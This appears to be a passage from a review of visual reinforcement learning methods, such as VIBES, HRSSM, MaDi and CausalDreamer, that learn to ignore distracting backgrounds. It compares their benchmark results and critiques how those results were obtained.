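The last term trains the encoder to keep whatever predicts the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the latent state, one from the world model $p$, which uses only the previous latent state and action, and one from an adversary $q$, which can use all the earlier images. If the adversary is optimal, the average logarithm of the fraction is at most zero. It reaches zero only when the previous latent state contains everything useful and the world model predicts correctly.

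Suppose the latent state records a robot arm's position but not its speed. The adversary can infer the speed from earlier images, so it predicts the next position better than the world model does. The encoder can close this gap by storing the speed. Leaving out the film creates no such gap, because the film doesn't help predict a latent state that omits it.

However, an encoder that stored the arm and everything about the film could also close the gap. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't penalise extra information. The pressure to drop the film comes from the encoder's limited capacity, because the encoder scales the 50 numbers to a vector of length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which loses fine details.

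This noise also weakens the link to bisimulation. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solution groups histories into a bisimulation if the latent state can be exactly sufficient for predicting rewards and its own future. Their noisy encoder can't meet that condition in any task worth learning, because any history could produce any latent value, though perhaps with a tiny probability. For the method they actually use, they prove only that training brings the latent state as close to exact sufficiency as the networks allow.

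### Moving backgrounds: the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks with changing videos, body colours and camera angles, all at the suite's easy level. They trained agents for 500,000 steps with four videos, then tested them with four others.

The closest competitor was HRSSM, introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024). It removes DreamerV3's image decoder and adds a bisimulation distance loss. It also hides random blocks of the video and trains the latent state computed from this masked video to match the one computed from the intact video. CoRe (2021) is a contrastive world model that learns to match its predicted next latent state to the encoding of the true image.

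The table shows mean returns with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | Six tasks | Reacher Easy | Runs | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 ± 12 | 5 | new |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 598 ± 63 | 5 | new |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 340 ± 118 | 10 | copied |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | 253 ± 78 | 10 | copied |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 332 ± 17 | 5 | new |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 68 ± 12 | 89 ± 21 | 5 | new |

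Freed and colleagues copied the scores for CoRe, CURL and a recurrent version of SAC from CoRe's 2021 paper. They took the scores for three other baselines, with five runs each, from Stone and colleagues' original tests. The table includes no factored method, so it provides no direct evidence about Denoised MDPs or IFactor.

VIBES's average lead over HRSSM is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but almost all of it comes from Reacher and Ball in Cup. Reacher is the only task on which the difference is significant. Without Reacher, VIBES would average 655 and CoRe 635. On Walker Walk, CoRe and CURL both did significantly better than VIBES.

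Reacher places its goal at random in each episode. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent's actions affect and leave too little capacity for a goal the agent can't move. VIBES has to predict the reward, which depends on the goal's position, so it keeps both the arm and the goal. IFactor's uncontrollable, reward-relevant group was designed for factors like this goal, and IFactor also did very well on Reacher with video backgrounds.

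The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DreamerV3 also predicts the reward and scored only 332. Its latent state probably has to encode the whole video too, which leaves less room for the small goal.

VIBES averaged 417 over the six tasks when a pixel decoder replaced its adversary, and 606 with neither a decoder nor an adversary, slightly above HRSSM. Of the 424 points between DreamerV3 and the full VIBES, about 140 therefore came with the change of architecture, 189 with dropping reconstruction, and 95 with the adversary. This split is approximate, because the version with a decoder also lacks one term of Dreamer's loss, but it suggests that removing the decoder mattered more than adding the adversary.

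VIBES can also simplify the state more than selecting variables could. In Reacher, rotating the arm and the goal together around the centre doesn't change the right action. Freed and colleagues found that the encoder placed some of these rotated scenes close together. A method that only sorts variables into groups would treat the arm's absolute angle as relevant and keep it.

### Still rooms and the effect of model size

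The comparison that does include factored methods is Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of a scanned room:

| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Informed Abstractions | 13.8 | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 | 3 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 | 3 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 | 6 |
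| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 434 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 | 6 |
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 | 6 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 | 6 |

At face value, this result counts against factoring. The large DreamerV3 isn't designed to separate factors, yet it scores four times as high as the Denoised MDP on Lift Cube and twelve times as high on Turn Faucet. Size alone can't explain this, because Task Informed Abstractions has more parameters than the large DreamerV3.

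But Freed and colleagues ran only the last three methods themselves. They copied the first three rows from Sun and colleagues, who had received data for several baselines from another researcher. The confidence intervals for the copied rows are also too narrow. Freed and colleagues calculated them with the multiplier for large samples, but with only three runs they should be more than twice as wide.

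The baseline's setup seems to matter even more. When Sun and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on Turn Faucet with an unofficial version of the code, it scored 138. The official version scored 851 in the newer tests. That gap is much larger than the one between HRSSM and the Denoised MDP, so a careful new run of the Denoised MDP might also give a very different score.

DreamerV3 also had 203,000 interactions with the environment, while VIBES had only 100,000, though both received about 100,000 training updates. This difference makes VIBES's performance more impressive and DreamerV3's advantage over the older methods harder to interpret. More than half of VIBES's parameters belong to the adversary, which the agent doesn't need after training.

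The benchmark suits a large model with a decoder because the rooms don't move and are the same in training and testing. With enough parameters, DreamerV3 can represent the room and still have capacity left for the cube. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the backgrounds are moving videos and testing uses new ones, the same version of DreamerV3 averaged less than half of HRSSM's score. Freed and colleagues tested only one size of DreamerV3 there, so it isn't clear how much of that gap a larger one would close.

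### Training on distorted images

Data augmentation trains the agent on altered copies of its observations. The factored methods were usually trained with videos already playing in the background. Augmentation is often used for a harder problem, in which the agent trains against a plain background and sees the videos only at test time. A factored model alone would help little here, because the training scenes contain no video for it to learn to classify as irrelevant.

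SVEA, a method from 2021, extends SAC by training the value estimate on both clean and altered images, while the policy trains only on clean ones. A common alteration is the overlay, which mixes the agent's image $o$ with an unrelated photograph $x$:

$$\delta(o) = 0.5\,o + 0.5\,x.$$

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that gives every pixel a brightness between 0 and 1 before the agent sees the image. The network learns from the errors in the value estimate, without a separate loss, and increases the number of parameters by 0.2 per cent.

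Grooten and colleagues tested the mask and the overlay separately and together. They trained all four versions on plain scenes for 500,000 steps, with the same basic network and five runs each, then tested them with unseen videos that also hid the floor. These are mean returns over six Control Suite tasks:

| | No overlay | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 (SAC) | 481 (SVEA) |
| Mask | 183 | 664 (MaDi) |

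Most comparisons lack this kind of control. The mask alone gained 8 points, while the overlay alone gained 306. Adding the mask to the overlay gained another 183. So learning to separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones was useful only when the training images varied.

This is because a plain background never causes an error in the value estimate, so the mask doesn't need to hide it. With overlays, a stored frame comes back with a different photograph on top each time, although its value hasn't changed, so hiding the background makes the estimate more reliable.

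With easier videos that left the floor visible, the mask mattered less, with MaDi averaging 863 and SVEA 845. Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red circle on a screen. At the end of an episode, MaDi earned 1.95 points per step with a plain screen and 0.74 with videos. SVEA earned 1.18 and 0.47. Both lost more than half of their reward with videos, so augmentation didn't solve the problem.

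The main objection to augmentation is that the designer has to know in advance what will change. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection and contrasts augmentation with methods such as Denoised MDPs that learn to separate relevant features. MaDi and SVEA benefited from advance knowledge of the test, because the photographs they lay over training images resemble video backgrounds. CURL probably benefited in a similar way in the test with the shaking camera.

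A badly chosen alteration can also remove something the agent needs. Random convolution, another common choice, passes the image through a layer with random weights, which changes its colours. If a driving agent had to give a junction the same value however the image was recoloured, it could no longer use the colour of the traffic light. Freed and colleagues argue more generally that, with augmentation, the designer's choice of distortion, rather than the reward, determines what the latent state keeps.

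Newer papers combine these approaches more often than they compare them. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) aims to separate out the task-relevant part of the representation, but it also augments each training batch with either overlays or random convolutions, chosen with equal probability. Its baselines include SVEA and other augmentation methods, so beating them would show how much separation adds to augmentation, but not whether separation can replace augmentation.

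*Dream to Generalize* (2025) trains a world model with contrastive learning instead of Dreamer's reconstruction and tests it on unseen distractions. It reports a 117 per cent improvement over earlier methods on the Control Suite, but only 14 per cent on Robosuite, a set of robot manipulation tasks.

### Pretrained encoders for imitation

An encoder trained on a large collection of images might already distinguish objects from their surroundings. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pretraining helps an agent that learns by imitating recorded behaviour. Its datasets contain a million steps each and cover walking robots, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot in mazes. The recordings include still and moving distractors, and the tests used new distractors of the same kinds.

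The baseline trained its encoder and policy together to copy the recorded actions. The alternatives first trained an encoder in another way, froze it, and then trained only the policy. None of them beat the baseline, but an encoder pretrained with one-step inverse dynamics matched it on the walking and running tasks. Encoders that learned to reconstruct images or predict their own next latent state did worse, as did DINO, a general image encoder.

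Ortiz and colleagues then checked what each encoder had kept. The baseline and the inverse dynamics encoder had both discarded the background and kept the most information about the robot's state. Learning to copy expert actions therefore already filters out much of the information that doesn't help to choose them, at least when there is plenty of expert data.

The filtering was incomplete. Agents that saw the simulator's state variables did only slightly better than agents that saw plain images, but much better than agents that saw images with moving distractors.

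Pretraining did help when expert data was scarce. With only 20 expert episodes, agents did better if their encoder had first learned from a large set of mixed-quality recordings, especially when distractors were present. Adding those recordings directly to the expert data made imitation worse because the agent also copied the bad actions. Four-legged robots given ten examples of a route to a hidden goal also did better if their encoder had first learned from recordings of many other routes.

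The study is a limited test of the methods discussed earlier. It used only the one-step form of inverse dynamics, which can lose controllable information. It also put DINO at a disadvantage by padding 64-by-64-pixel images to DINO's input size of 224 by 224, so the scene filled only 8 per cent of the input.

### Pretrained encoders in world models

World models seemed to benefit even less. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put frozen pretrained encoders into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, a world model that plans without a decoder. The encoders included CLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Across ten tasks, agents with encoders trained from scratch learned at least as fast in most cases. They also did better on average with colours, sizes and objects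 unseen in training.

Poor reward prediction seems to be part of the explanation. Across encoders, agents with larger errors in predicted reward performed worse, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation with errors in the predicted latent state was only −0.22 and not significant. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the features of general image encoders don't make the reward easy to predict, because the encoders were trained without it. A pretrained encoder may thus represent every object in a scene without distinguishing the ones relevant to the reward.

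*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats this negative result for world models, but reports that pretrained encoders help agents without a world model. It also reports that pretraining for a particular reward helps in similar settings and does poorly in different ones, the same trade-off as in reward-based abstractions.

In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) used harder tests and got different results. Schneider and colleagues had varied colours and sizes during training, then tested new values of the same properties. Jones and colleagues changed a property that had stayed constant in training, such as the texture of a table or the weather on a road.

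They replaced the encoder of a 200-million-parameter DreamerV3 and trained each version three times. The pretrained encoder was either frozen, trainable in its last quarter, or fully trainable. The table shows how much of its score, measured from the level of a random agent, each version lost:

| Change | Encoder trained from scratch | Best DINOv2 version |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (last quarter trainable) |
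| Moderately bad weather | 79% | 6% (frozen) |
| Severe weather at night | 87% | 33% (frozen) |

A loss of 106 per cent means the agent did worse than one acting at random. It tended to turn its camera away from the table. With the milder kind of change that Schneider and colleagues used, the encoder trained from scratch was again the best, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Pretraining still didn't make the agents learn faster.

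The test also shows that a large model isn't enough. The world model had about 200 million parameters in every version, roughly twenty times as many as the large DreamerV3 on Realistic ManiSkill, but its performance still collapsed in unfamiliar weather when its encoder had been trained only on sunny conditions.

The pretrained encoders were larger than the one trained from scratch and received sharper images, which could account for part of their advantage. But the fully trainable versions, which were just as large and received the same images, also failed with the new table and in severe weather. Jones and colleagues found that full training had made these encoders lose much of what they had learned about ordinary photographs. Keeping that knowledge therefore seems to have protected the other versions.

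### Adding the four groups to a pretrained model

CausalDreamer, which Jha and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines pretraining with factoring. It starts from a world model with 350 million parameters, pretrained on recordings of 200 tasks. The model's tokenizer, an encoder that turns each frame into a set of latent vectors, stays frozen. Four new networks re-encode those vectors into the four groups, and the part of the model that predicts the future then trains further on their output.

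To separate the effect of the groups from that of extra training, Jha and colleagues also trained the original prediction model for the same number of steps on the same data, without re-encoding anything. All versions chose actions by imagining many action sequences and comparing their predicted rewards. On the score's scale, 0 is a random agent and 1 an expert:

| Tasks | Pretrained model | Matched control | CausalDreamer |
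|---|---|---|---|
| 10 known tasks | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered tasks | 0.246 | not tested | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | not tested | −0.055 |

Extra training alone evidently didn't produce the gain on known tasks. But the gain is small, and all three models remain much closer to a random agent than to an expert. The control's figure also comes from only 10 of the 20 starting conditions.

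Whether CausalDreamer beat the pretrained model on altered tasks depended on what changed. With new backgrounds, CausalDreamer scored 0.175 and the pretrained model 0.088 on catching a ball in a cup, and 0.316 and 0.087 on turning an object with a finger. When a banana replaced the cube that the robot had to push, CausalDreamer scored 0.222 and the pretrained model 0.005. With a new maze layout, CausalDreamer did worse on all three tasks. In the new environments, neither model was meaningfully better than a random agent.

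This pattern makes some sense, because a reward-irrelevant group should capture a change of background, while the walls of a maze affect which route earns the reward. But the pattern rests on two or three tasks of each kind, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests. In a rough check using the scores for each task, the average gain over the pretrained model is 0.024 on the known tasks (standard error across tasks about 0.025) and 0.061 on the altered tasks (standard error about 0.058). Either gain could easily be chance.

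The matched control is also incomplete because it omits CausalDreamer's four extra networks and small decoder. These took 72 GPU-hours to train before the shared stage began, and they learned partly from reward. A stronger control would include the same extra networks and reward training, but let every network see the action and contribute to the reward prediction.

Jha and colleagues found some separation in the representation itself. They replayed the same movements in front of two different backgrounds and measured how much each group changed. The reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79 per cent of the change in the cup task and 74 per cent in the finger task. In the original latent vectors, split into parts of the same size, the figures were 44 and 46 per cent. The separation was partial, since about a fifth to a quarter of the change still occurred in the groups meant for reward-relevant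 information.

It is less clear how this separation could help the agent, because CausalDreamer's whole prediction model, including the part that predicts rewards for planning, receives all four groups. The action can also affect every group during prediction. As a next step, Jha and colleagues propose letting the action affect only the controllable groups and predicting reward only from the reward-relevant ones, which would let them test whether the planner does better without the rest.
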